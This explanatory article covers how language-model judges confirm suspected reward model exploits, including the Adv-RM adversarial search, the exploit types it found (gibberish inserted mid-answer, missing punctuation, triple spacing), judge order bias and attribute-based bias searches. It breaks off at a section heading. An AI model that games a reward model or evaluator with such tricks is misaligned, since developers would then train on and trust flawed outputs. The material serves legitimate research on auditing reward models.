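# Using language models as judges to confirm suspected reward model exploits

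## What a suspected reward model exploit is, and what a judge is asked to confirm

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that helps turn a text predictor into a chat assistant. During RLHF, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Reward models have flaws, so they give high scores to some responses that a careful reader would find poor. Researchers who search for such responses collect suspected cases and then need to check which ones really are poor. One common way is to ask a second language model, called the judge.

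### How a reward model learns its scores

The training data are comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt $x$ with two responses and marks one as better, $y_w$, and the other as worse, $y_\ell$. The developer then adjusts the reward model $R_\theta$ to minimize a loss, given here in the notation of Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x, y_w) - R_\theta(x, y_\ell)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

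This is the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It treats $\sigma$ of the score difference as the probability that a person prefers the first response. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the better response leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the other response's.

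The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the result. A score of 7 means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The labels are relative too. Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative it was compared with, and that both may be wrong. A high score therefore does not guarantee a good response, even on the data used to train the reward model.

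### Why the score can rise while quality falls

The language model in training goes by the name of policy. In the usual setup it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_\theta(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot|x)\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the model it started from, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the first has moved from the second. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A cruder method, best-of-$n$ sampling, needs no training: the model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This also moves the output away from the starting model, by $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

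*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of what happens when optimization against a reward model goes on too long. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. The experimenters then optimized against a small model while tracking the large model's score. That score is the gold reward, the general term for whatever an experiment treats as true quality. In other experiments, it comes from human raters or an exact answer key.

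As optimization went on, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the small model's score went on rising. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-$n$ and for reinforcement learning, with separately fitted constants (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the price above). The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this form on data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked it at $n = 60{,}000$, where it held. The KL penalty, which one might expect to prevent the fall, behaved like stopping early: it gave no measurably better gold reward at a given distance, though they caution that this finding may depend on the training settings.

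More preference data delays the fall, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward they could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, and that quantity grows by only about 40 per cent over a 500-fold increase in data. (Plain $\log M$ fitted their main experiment nearly as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slowness.)

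Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in that data, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then produces answers so long that the rule no longer holds. Luck also explains part of the gap between the two scores. Suppose the reward model's score is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. Picking the highest score then selects for favourable noise as well as quality, and if both are normally distributed, only the fraction $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ of the apparent gain is real, which is half when the variances are equal. Noise of this kind shrinks the gain but cannot make the gold reward fall.

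A response can therefore be overrated and still be an improvement. To call it an exploit, one has to show that it is worse than some response with a lower score.

### Why the reward model cannot settle the matter

Bukharin and colleagues write this condition down. A pair of responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to one prompt exposes an exploit if

$$R_\theta(x,y_1) > R_\theta(x,y_2) \quad \text{while} \quad R_{\mathrm{gold}}(x,y_1) < R_{\mathrm{gold}}(x,y_2)$$

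Anyone who can run the reward model can check the first inequality. Checking the second requires information beyond the score, because an excellent answer and an exploit can both score 7. Bukharin and colleagues found that three reward models that did well on a public benchmark gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. A suspected exploit is a high-scoring output that someone's search or audit has flagged.

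Strong disagreement between two reward models trained on the same preferences from different random seeds is a decent reason to suspect a response, but a lack of disagreement is little evidence that the response is good. Bukharin and colleagues measured the correlation between this disagreement and the reward from a gold reward model. It was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from a policy they had trained to find exploits. Gao and colleagues also warned that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another, in which case two of them can share a mistake and show no disagreement.

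When $y_1$ and $y_2$ are nearly alike, the pair can satisfy both inequalities by chance. In their synthetic experiments, Bukharin and colleagues therefore also counted attacks under a stricter rule, which requires the suspect's gold reward to be more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average for ordinary responses. Where human raters or language models supplied the gold reward, the researchers used only the simple comparison, which shows which response is worse but not by how much.

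### Why the second opinion comes from a language model

Human raters would be the natural choice, but they are hard to use at large volumes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which made the systematic case for using language models as judges, calls human evaluation the gold standard but also "exceptionally slow and costly". To draw their curves, Aouad and colleagues needed gold scores for 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, a little over a million responses.

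Lambert dates language models' ability to act as judges to the step from GPT-3.5 to models of GPT-4's class. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. The judges available in late 2026 are far better than GPT-4, so this figure probably underestimates their agreement with humans on ordinary chatbot answers. But high agreement on ordinary answers does not guarantee high agreement on suspected exploits, which come from a process that selects for high scores from a model of human preference.

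Manning's preview of Lambert's book describes AI feedback as far cheaper than human feedback, with less noise and more bias, and recommends sending hard or high-stakes items to people. Bias is the bigger problem when confirming exploits, because repeated calls to the judge can average out noise but not a bias that the judge shares with the reward model.

### What the judge is asked

Zheng and colleagues distinguish three ways to use a language model as a judge, and more recent texts such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still list them. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a prompt and two responses, then names the better response or declares a tie. In single grading, it reads one response and assigns a score, for instance from 1 to 10. The third way adds a reference answer to either of these methods, for the judge to read alongside the responses.

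Pairwise comparison matches the definition of an exploit, which is a claim about two responses. Single grades are cheaper in bulk but less reliable, because they can miss small differences and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. The two formats can also contradict each other. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may give one response a 5 and another a 4 and still not favour the first in a direct comparison. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. An experimenter who grades each response separately and then subtracts the grades may therefore confirm a different set of suspected exploits from one who compares the responses directly.

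A reference answer matters most when the judge might not know the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with two answers shown in both orders, and counted how often it called a wrong answer correct. It did so in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt, 6 when asked to reason step by step, and 3 when given a reference answer. Twenty judgements by a 2023 model are weak evidence about current models. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but went wrong after reading the proposed answers. Open-ended prompts, where much of the search for exploits takes place, usually have no reference answer.

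Judges are also asked how an agent got its score. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and has Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the records of each run. The two models decide whether the improvement in the benchmark score is genuine or the result of reward hacking, meaning that the agent raised its score by illegitimate means. The judge has no second response for comparison, so it must rely on its own idea of legitimate work.

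### The possible outcomes, and two opposite meanings of "false positive"

For a direct comparison between a suspected exploit and another response, the possibilities are these:

| Judge's verdict on the suspected exploit | The output is in fact poor | The output is in fact good |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the other response | Confirmed exploit, correctly | Confirmed exploit on paper; in truth a false alarm |
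| Better than the other response | False acceptance | Suspicion rightly dropped |
| No stable preference | Undecided | Undecided |

The last row exists because many experimenters ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time. Under this both-order rule, a verdict counts only if the judge prefers the same response both times; Zheng and colleagues treat anything else as a tie. The experimenter can see which row a case falls into, but needs a gold reward from outside the judge to learn the column. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from needing that outside reward.

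Published error rates need converting to common definitions before they are compared, because papers use "false positive" in opposite ways. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of the automatic checkers that grade answers during training, a false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming tasks, it is an honest solution that the detector flags as a hack. The first paper treats "correct" as the positive result and the second treats "exploit" as positive, so "false negative" also has opposite meanings in the two papers.

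The term "false positive" can easily mislead because papers use it for opposite errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses it for false acceptances, and reports that a language model grading 500 mathematics answers made 168 of them, or 33.6 per cent. *BenchShield* (2026) uses it for false alarms, and reports a rate of 62.5 per cent for a language model that looked for reward hacking in transcripts of agents' runs. False acceptances in that test are counted as false negatives, at a rate of 65 per cent. The denominators also differ. The 33.6 per cent is a share of all 500 answers, whereas *Before the Model Learns the Bug* divides by the wrong answers only, which would give a higher rate for the same 168 errors.

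From here on, false acceptance means that the judge approves a poor output, and false alarm means that it rejects a good one, even where the original paper uses other terms. Which error is more common depends on the judge. A synthesis of such studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), finds that model-based graders lean towards accepting, with exceptions such as the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0 per cent of artificially corrupted answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of correct ones.

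### How an exploit survives the check

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search turns up 100 suspected exploits, all of which really are poor responses. The judge rates 70 as worse than the comparison response and 18 as better, and its verdict on the other 12 changes when the order of the two responses is swapped. The write-up will probably report a confirmation rate of 70 per cent. The other 30 exploits go unconfirmed, 18 because the judge preferred them and 12 because its verdicts were inconsistent.

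The judge rated 18 of them as improvements. Each now has a high score from the reward model and a favourable comparison from the judge, and a developer may reasonably take this agreement as evidence that the reward model was right. If the developer then uses these responses as examples of good behaviour, the flaw passes into the next model. The damage can be traced, because the 18 verdicts are on file and a human rater could reread them.

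A count of confirmed exploits leaves out the 12 undecided cases, though nobody claims that they are good, so the reward model looks a little sounder than it is. Other exploits never reach the judge. The search by Bukharin and colleagues keeps only responses that one reward model scores high and a second scores low, with an unusually wide gap between the two scores. It therefore misses poor responses that both models score high.

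## Confirming a single suspected exploit by comparing two responses

Bukharin and colleagues published their search, Adv-RM, in April 2025. They showed its outputs to people as well as to two language models, so each judge's confirmation rate can be compared with the human rate.

### How Adv-RM finds its suspects

Adv-RM trains a language model, called the adversarial policy, to write responses that fool a reward model. The policy starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model. Adv-RM uses two reward models: the target $R_1$, whose flaws the experimenters want to expose, and $R_2$, which serves as a check on the target. Both models' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each prompt $x$ has a threshold $T(x)$, the target's average score for ordinary responses to that prompt.

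The obvious plan would be to reward the policy for any large disagreement between the two models, as long as the target's score stays above the threshold. The trouble is that both models may like a response and differ only on how much. Bukharin and colleagues therefore chose this reward instead:

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

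The constant $C$ makes missing the threshold always worse than clearing it. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a low score from the second model adds to the reward, and the experiment used values of 8, 10 and 12. With $\lambda = 10$ and a threshold of 0, a response that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model gets a reward of 21, while a response that scores 3 with the target and 1 with the second model gets −7. So once a response clears the threshold, the policy gains little by raising the target's score further, and almost all of its reward comes from lowering the second model's score. A "high" score in this experiment only means above average for ordinary responses.

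A filter selects suspected exploits from the many responses produced during training. The target's score must exceed $T(x)$, and the gap $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ must have a z-score above 1.96. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the gap exceeds its average for ordinary responses. If those gaps follow a normal distribution, about one ordinary response in forty would meet the z-score condition by chance.

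Each part of the method matters. In synthetic experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and the strict rule counted a success only if the suspect's gold reward was far below average. Under that rule, the full method succeeded on 92.9 per cent of prompts. Success fell to 73.3 per cent without the filter, 16.4 per cent with equal weights on the two reward models, and zero without the threshold. The zero is probably because a policy that doesn't have to score well on the target model can earn its reward by writing text that both models score poorly.

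For the main test, Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark: a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters and two Nemotron models, one with 70 billion (built on Llama 3.1) and one with 340 billion. The 70B Nemotron model provided the second opinion in the attacks on the other two, and an in-house reward model provided it in the attack on the 70B model. Training one adversarial policy took about 12 hours on 16 A100 GPUs. The exploits transferred weakly in the Skywork case and not at all between the two Nemotron models, so confirming a flaw in one reward model is weak evidence that another has it.

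Others have since looked for ways to find exploits without a second reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the target reward model's own scores to steer text generation towards responses that it scores incorrectly. Both kinds of search produce suspected exploits that someone still has to check.

### From suspicion to verdict

A low score from $R_2$ is only a reason for suspicion, since $R_2$ may be the one that is wrong. Bukharin and colleagues therefore applied the definition of an exploit directly on 128 held-out prompts, using three sources of gold reward: human annotators, Llama 3 405B (the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family) and DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model).

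Each prompt has a suspect response $y_1$ and a comparison response $y_2$. The judge compares them twice, once with $y_1$ first and once with $y_2$ first. The attack succeeds if the target scores $y_1$ above $y_2$ and the judge picks $y_2$ both times. Any other result counts as a failed attack, including when the judge's choice changes with the order.

Four human annotators compared 50 samples for each method. They did not know which method had produced which response, and they could rate the two responses as similar in quality.

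Two simpler attacks served as baselines. TextFooler takes an ordinary response, replaces words with synonyms in about a hundred ways, and keeps the version that raises the target's score most. Reward model over-optimization is ordinary reinforcement learning run for too long, in this case for 240 steps when 80 gave the best results. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks, with standard errors in brackets.

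| Target reward model | Attack | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | TextFooler | 19.6 (5.6) | 56 (4.4) | 2 (1.2) |
| | Over-optimization | 20.0 (5.7) | 32 (4.0) | 14 (3.0) |
| | Adv-RM | 100 (0.0) | 99 (0.7) | 99 (0.7) |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | TextFooler | 13.2 (4.9) | 27 (3.9) | 1 (0.9) |
| | Over-optimization | 23.6 (6.1) | 7 (2.2) | 3 (1.5) |
| | Adv-RM | 83.0 (5.1) | 71 (4.1) | 24 (3.7) |
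| Nemotron 340B | TextFooler | 17.9 (5.2) | 38 (4.3) | 2 (1.2) |
| | Over-optimization | 17.7 (5.2) | 23 (3.8) | 19 (3.5) |
| | Adv-RM | 78.9 (5.8) | 76 (4.1) | 82 (3.4) |

Adv-RM ranks first for every reward model under all three sources of judgments, so any one of them is enough to identify the most effective attack. The size of the success rate is much less dependable.

### Where people and judges part ways

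On Llama-Nemotron 70B, people confirmed 83 per cent of Adv-RM's attacks, R1 confirmed 71 per cent and Llama 405B confirmed only 24 per cent. The 12-point gap between people and R1 has a standard error of about 6.6 points, so it could be due to chance. The 59-point gap between people and Llama 405B is more than nine standard errors. A team using only Llama 405B as a judge would have concluded that the reward model withstood about three-quarters of the attacks.

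Llama 405B confirmed 99 per cent of the attacks on Skywork and 82 per cent of those on Nemotron 340B, close to the human rates, so it was not a poor judge in general. It may have done worse on Llama-Nemotron 70B because of the kind of flaw involved. The exploits for that model included long, otherwise normal answers with gibberish in the middle. Those for Skywork included responses that only repeated the prompt, and those for Nemotron 340B included responses without punctuation, which are both easy to spot. The judge and Llama-Nemotron 70B also both come from Meta's Llama family, so they may miss the same flaws, though the table alone is not enough to establish this. Either way, a judge's good result on one reward model's exploits is weak evidence of how well it will do on another's.

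The success rate doesn't distinguish between two possible outcomes in the other 76 per cent of cases. Llama 405B may have preferred the gibberish in both orders, which would be false acceptance, or its preference may have changed when the responses swapped places. Bukharin and colleagues warn that language model judges may considerably underestimate the success of their attacks, because the exploits can fool judges too.

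The TextFooler row for Skywork is different. People confirmed about 20 per cent, R1 56 per cent and Llama 405B 2 per cent. R1's rate was above the human rate for all three reward models. Some of its extra confirmations may be false alarms, and others may be differences too small for people to care about. A response with a few odd synonyms is hardly different from the original, so an annotator could reasonably answer "similar quality", which counted as a failed attack, even if R1 was right that the wording was slightly worse.

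The synthetic experiments suggest that these differences really are small. There, TextFooler succeeded on 18.8 per cent of the test prompts under the simple comparison and on none under the strict rule. It sometimes made a response a little worse, or seemed to by chance, but never made it much worse. (Over-optimized policies also often wrote good responses with small quirks such as too much formatting, so low confirmation rates in those rows need not be the judge's fault.)

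These rates come from different samples. People saw about 50 items per method and the judges saw 128, so the table does not show whether a judge and a person agreed about any particular response. Rates on identical items would not show this either. If people confirmed 83 per cent of a set and R1 confirmed 71 per cent of the same set, they could agree on anything from 54 to 88 per cent of the items. Finding out which exploits a judge misses requires both verdicts on the same response.

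### Order bias

The judges had to see every pair twice because a language model's preference can depend on which response it reads first, which is called order bias or position bias. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) isolated this bias in four small judges (Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B), using settings that remove random variation. No verdict changed when they repeated 100 comparisons in the same order, but between 19 and 47 changed, depending on the judge, when they swapped the responses.

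Larger and newer judges do better, on the whole. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how often a swap changed the verdict for 17 judges in March and April 2026, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. They used MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Some of their results, as percentages of pairs:

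| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7 | 25.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9 | 36.7 |
| Average of all 17 judges | 9.9 | 17.3 |

The strongest current judges seem to be at least as steady. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, showed fifteen language model judges 1,850 pairs in both orders. GPT-6 Astra was the most stable, and on the harder benchmarks its accuracy changed by less than a point when the better answer switched position.

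How often a judge changes its verdict when the responses are swapped depends on the kind of text. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 12.7 per cent of MT-Bench pairs, but *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that it did so on 78.7 per cent of pairs in WP-Bench, where the outputs are long. Recent models can also be inconsistent. In *mimeo* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro kept its verdict on quality for only 32 per cent of the swapped pairs in one experiment and 35 per cent in another. Because that judge could also declare ties, guessing would not be expected to give 50 per cent, but the figures are still very low.

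The direction of the bias varies too. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts on a set of summaries. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave far fewer such verdicts, 142, and they were less lopsided. The same judge can also lean in opposite directions on different material. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini to compare school reading texts for ease of understanding, and then to compare student essays. When its two verdicts conflicted, it had favoured the first slot in 97 per cent of cases with the reading texts and in 3 per cent with the essays. An experimenter therefore cannot measure the bias once and subtract it from later results.

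An average can also hide position bias. In tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini chose the first response almost exactly half the time on MT-Bench (1.3 percentage points off), but swapping the order of the responses changed 13.7 per cent of its verdicts. Its leanings towards the first and second positions nearly cancelled out over the whole set, so the average doesn't help someone checking whether order affected the verdict on a single exploit.

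Order matters most when two responses are close in quality. Brocai and Becker sorted their pairs by how far apart human raters had placed the two texts. On the reading texts, GPT-5.4 mini kept its verdict after a swap for 66 per cent of the closest quarter of pairs and 96 per cent of the furthest quarter. They explain this with the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies the reward model's training loss. If two texts have a true quality gap of $\Delta$, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts are $\log \sigma(\Delta)$ and $\log \sigma(-\Delta)$, which differ by exactly $|\Delta|$. When $\Delta$ is near zero, the two verdicts are about equally likely and a reversal changes the log-probability very little, but a reversal at a large $\Delta$ is strong evidence that the judge has made a mistake.

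An undecided verdict on a suspected exploit may therefore mean that the suspect is not much worse than the other response, as with many of TextFooler's synonym swaps. If the suspect is plainly bad, an undecided verdict more likely means that the judge missed the flaw. A weak judge can fail even on easy cases. Gemma-3-4B, for example, kept its verdict on just 46 per cent of the pairs of reading texts that were furthest apart. These texts all came from school materials, so it is unclear how strongly the pattern holds for reward model exploits.

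A judge can give conflicting verdicts even when the responses stay in the same order. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran the same comparisons ten times in the same order. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times on 76 to 82 per cent of the items, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 92.5 per cent. Shaik and colleagues used a control that separates this randomness from order bias with little extra compute: they repeated a sample of comparisons without the swap.

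### What the both-order rule keeps and what it loses

Suppose that every suspect in a set really is worse than its comparison response. On 30 per cent of the pairs, the judge picks whichever response comes first, regardless of content. On the remaining 70 per cent it ignores the order and gives the right verdict nine times in ten. The results, in per cent of all pairs, depend on how the experimenter presents them:

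| Presentation | Confirmed | False acceptance | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect always second | 93 | 7 | 0 |
| Suspect always first | 63 | 37 | 0 |
| One comparison in random order | 78 | 22 | 0 |
| Both orders, with the both-order rule | 63 | 7 | 30 |

The 63 per cent comes from $0.7 \times 0.9$ and the 7 per cent from $0.7 \times 0.1$. A single comparison in random order adds half of the order-driven pairs, 15 points, to each figure. If the suspect always comes second, the judge appears to be an excellent detector of exploits, with 93 per cent confirmed, but 30 of those 93 points come from the order of the responses rather than their content.

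The both-order rule cuts false acceptances from 22 to 7 per cent compared with a single random comparison. Every suspect in this example is a real exploit, but the rule also lowers the share confirmed from 78 to 63 per cent. Bukharin and colleagues count undecided pairs as failed attacks, so they would report a 63 per cent success rate here.

When some of the suspected responses are actually good, a larger share of the stricter rule's confirmations are correct. If 60 of 100 suspected responses are poor and 40 are good, the same judge using the both-order rule confirms about 38 of the poor responses and wrongly confirms about 3 of the good ones, so 93 per cent of its confirmations are right. With one comparison in random order, it confirms about 47 poor responses and 9 good ones, so 84 per cent are right. Someone who plans to retrain the reward model on the confirmed cases would probably prefer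 the both-order rule for its accuracy. However, it confirms about nine fewer poor responses, which matters to someone who wants to know how many exploits there are.

Suppose a judge has no order bias but makes random errors 10 per cent of the time, independently on each call. Asked twice about each pair, it would pick the better response both times on 81 per cent of pairs, pick the worse response both times on 1 per cent, and give conflicting answers on 18 per cent. Requiring both answers to agree would therefore remove nine-tenths of the false acceptances.

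The rule cannot remove an error that the judge makes in either order, like the 7 per cent in the table. Swapping the responses changed between 32 and 50 per cent of the JudgeBench verdicts from the four small judges that Shaik and colleagues tested. Where the verdict changed, the original one had been right 47 to 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance, so discarding these verdicts lost very little information. But the verdicts that stayed the same were right only 60 to 69 per cent of the time. These are weak judges on hard questions, and the best models of 2026 are far more accurate on the same benchmark. Still, consistency alone does not show that a verdict is correct. Norman and colleagues make a similar point about repetition, since Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable judges in their study and also had the strongest order bias.

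### How to count the undecided pairs

The both-order rule is common practice, but experimenters disagree about what to do with a conflict. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) records a win only if the preference holds in both orders and calls everything else a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did in 2023. Studies that test judges often use a harsher measure. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) defines it as consistent accuracy:

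$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{V}(x) = V^*(x) \wedge \hat{V}(\bar{x}) = V^*(\bar{x})\right]$$

Here $P$ is the set of pairs, $\bar{x}$ is the pair $x$ in reverse order, $\hat{V}$ is the judge's verdict and $V^*$ is the correct one. A pair counts towards consistent accuracy only if the judge's verdict is correct in both orders. In the worked example, consistent accuracy would be 63 per cent, the same as the confirmed share.

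Counting a conflict as a failure is cautious when claiming that a judge is good or an attack is strong, but not when a developer asks whether a reward model is safe to train against, because it misses exploits. Reporting the confirmed, accepted and undecided shares separately avoids this problem. With shares of 63, 7 and 30 per cent, a reader can see that between 63 and 93 per cent of the suspected exploits could be real, even before allowing for the judge's consistent mistakes.

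### The price of asking twice

The rule doubles the number of judgements, which adds little expense at the scale of Adv-RM, where three reward models, three attacks and 128 prompts make 1,152 pairs. In September 2026, Li, Miao and colleagues measured a cost of about $12.18 per 1,000 judgements for GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. At that price, judging every pair in the second order would add about $14 for texts of similar length. For a million pairs, it would add about $12,000, and cheaper methods become attractive.

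One option is to predict which verdicts a swap would change and swap only those pairs. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on a judge's internal activations, recorded just before it gave its first verdict. Given one pair whose verdict flips and one whose verdict does not, the classifier assigns the higher risk to the pair that flips 62 per cent of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 85 per cent for Qwen3-8B, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Shaik and colleagues did not measure how many judgements this would save. The method also requires access to the judge's internals, which rules out closed models such as GPT-6 Astra.

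Another option is to use a cheap judge first and an expensive one only where needed. Li, Miao and colleagues did this with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no explanation. They ran JEV with the responses in both orders and averaged the probabilities. The average can settle some conflicts that the both-order rule would leave undecided. Suppose a judge gives the suspect a 60 per cent chance of being the better response when it comes first, and 10 per cent when it comes second. The verdicts conflict, but the average is 35 per cent, which counts against the suspect. If the judge instead favoured the first response by the same amount in both orders, the average would be 50 per cent and the pair would remain undecided.

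JEV sent 31 per cent of 1,610 held-out pairs, those with a low average confidence, to GPT-6 Astra. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41 per cent as much. Confidence was also a good guide to order bias. JEV's verdict changed with the order of the responses on 95 of the 1,850 pairs, and only 3 of these had an average confidence of 0.9 or more.

This arrangement is least reliable when the worse response is more elaborately written. In such cases, 7.9 per cent of JEV's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.5 per cent when the better response was more elaborate. Averaging both orders does not remove these errors, and the pairs never reach the stronger judge because JEV's verdicts on them are confident.

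## Confirming a general flaw with edited pairs of responses

A confirmed exploit is one bad response to one prompt. To repair a reward model, a developer usually needs a more general finding, such as that the model overrates long answers, and even many confirmed exploits may not provide one. For example, a response with gibberish in the middle may also be longer and more formal than the response it outscored, and the comparison alone doesn't show which difference raised the score.

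In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) test one difference at a time. A language model proposes an attribute, such as "triple spaces between words". Another language model, the rewriter, edits ordinary responses to add the attribute. The two versions of each response, which differ as far as possible only in that attribute, are called an edited pair. The reward model scores both versions and a judge compares them.

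### Two measurements for each attribute

Let $y_{A=1}$ be the version of a response $y$ with attribute $A$, and $y_{A=0}$ the version without it. Each attribute gets two numbers, taken over many prompts and responses:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y_{A=1}) - R(x, y_{A=0})\right], \qquad J(A) = \Pr\left[\text{the judge prefers } y_{A=1} \text{ to } y_{A=0}\right]$$

$R(A)$ is the average change in reward from adding the attribute, and $J(A)$ is the judge's win rate for the version that has it. An attribute counts as a bias of the reward model if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$. These are the same two inequalities that define an exploit, except that they use the judge's preferences as the gold reward and average over pairs instead of comparing a single pair.

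On questions about politics, triple spacing raised the reward by about 1.2 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that increase predicts that a person would prefer the triple-spaced version 77 per cent of the time, but the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred it 2 per cent of the time.

Wang and colleagues considered a simpler definition that skips editing and compares the average reward of natural responses that have an attribute with the average for those that don't. They rejected it because some attributes almost never appear in natural responses. None of their sampled responses had triple spaces, for example. Natural responses also differ in many ways at once (those with section headers are probably longer too), and editing is meant to keep everything but the attribute the same.

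To save money, they used the original response as the version without the attribute and asked the rewriter only to add it. This works well for triple spacing, but less well for attributes that are already common in the original responses. For example, a third of the original responses to believers in conspiracy theories already praised the user's vigilance, so adding more praise to those responses probably understates the effect.

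### Searching for attributes

The search covers 20 topics that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand, from Python debugging to dream interpretation. Six language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered synthetic user prompts on each topic, and Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, scored the answers.

A language model then reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes attributes that might explain the order. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores first, so that the answers with the highest reward appear to have the lowest. The model therefore has to explain why those answers scored badly, which makes it more likely to propose attributes that a reader would dislike.

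Each topic starts with 64 proposals. The search measures $R(A)$ and discards the attributes that raise the reward least. It then measures $J(A)$ for the rest and discards those that the judge prefers most often. Of the remaining attributes, it keeps those that best combine high reward with a low win rate, and a language model writes four variations on each. After five rounds, the search has tested 320 attributes and keeps at most ten.

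Wang and colleagues also tried running the same total of 320 tests in three rounds or one, instead of five. The five-round search looked best, but they ran each version only once and say firm conclusions would need more runs. Calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 made up most of the cost, so they audited only the Skywork-V2 family.

### Safeguards against bad edits and luck

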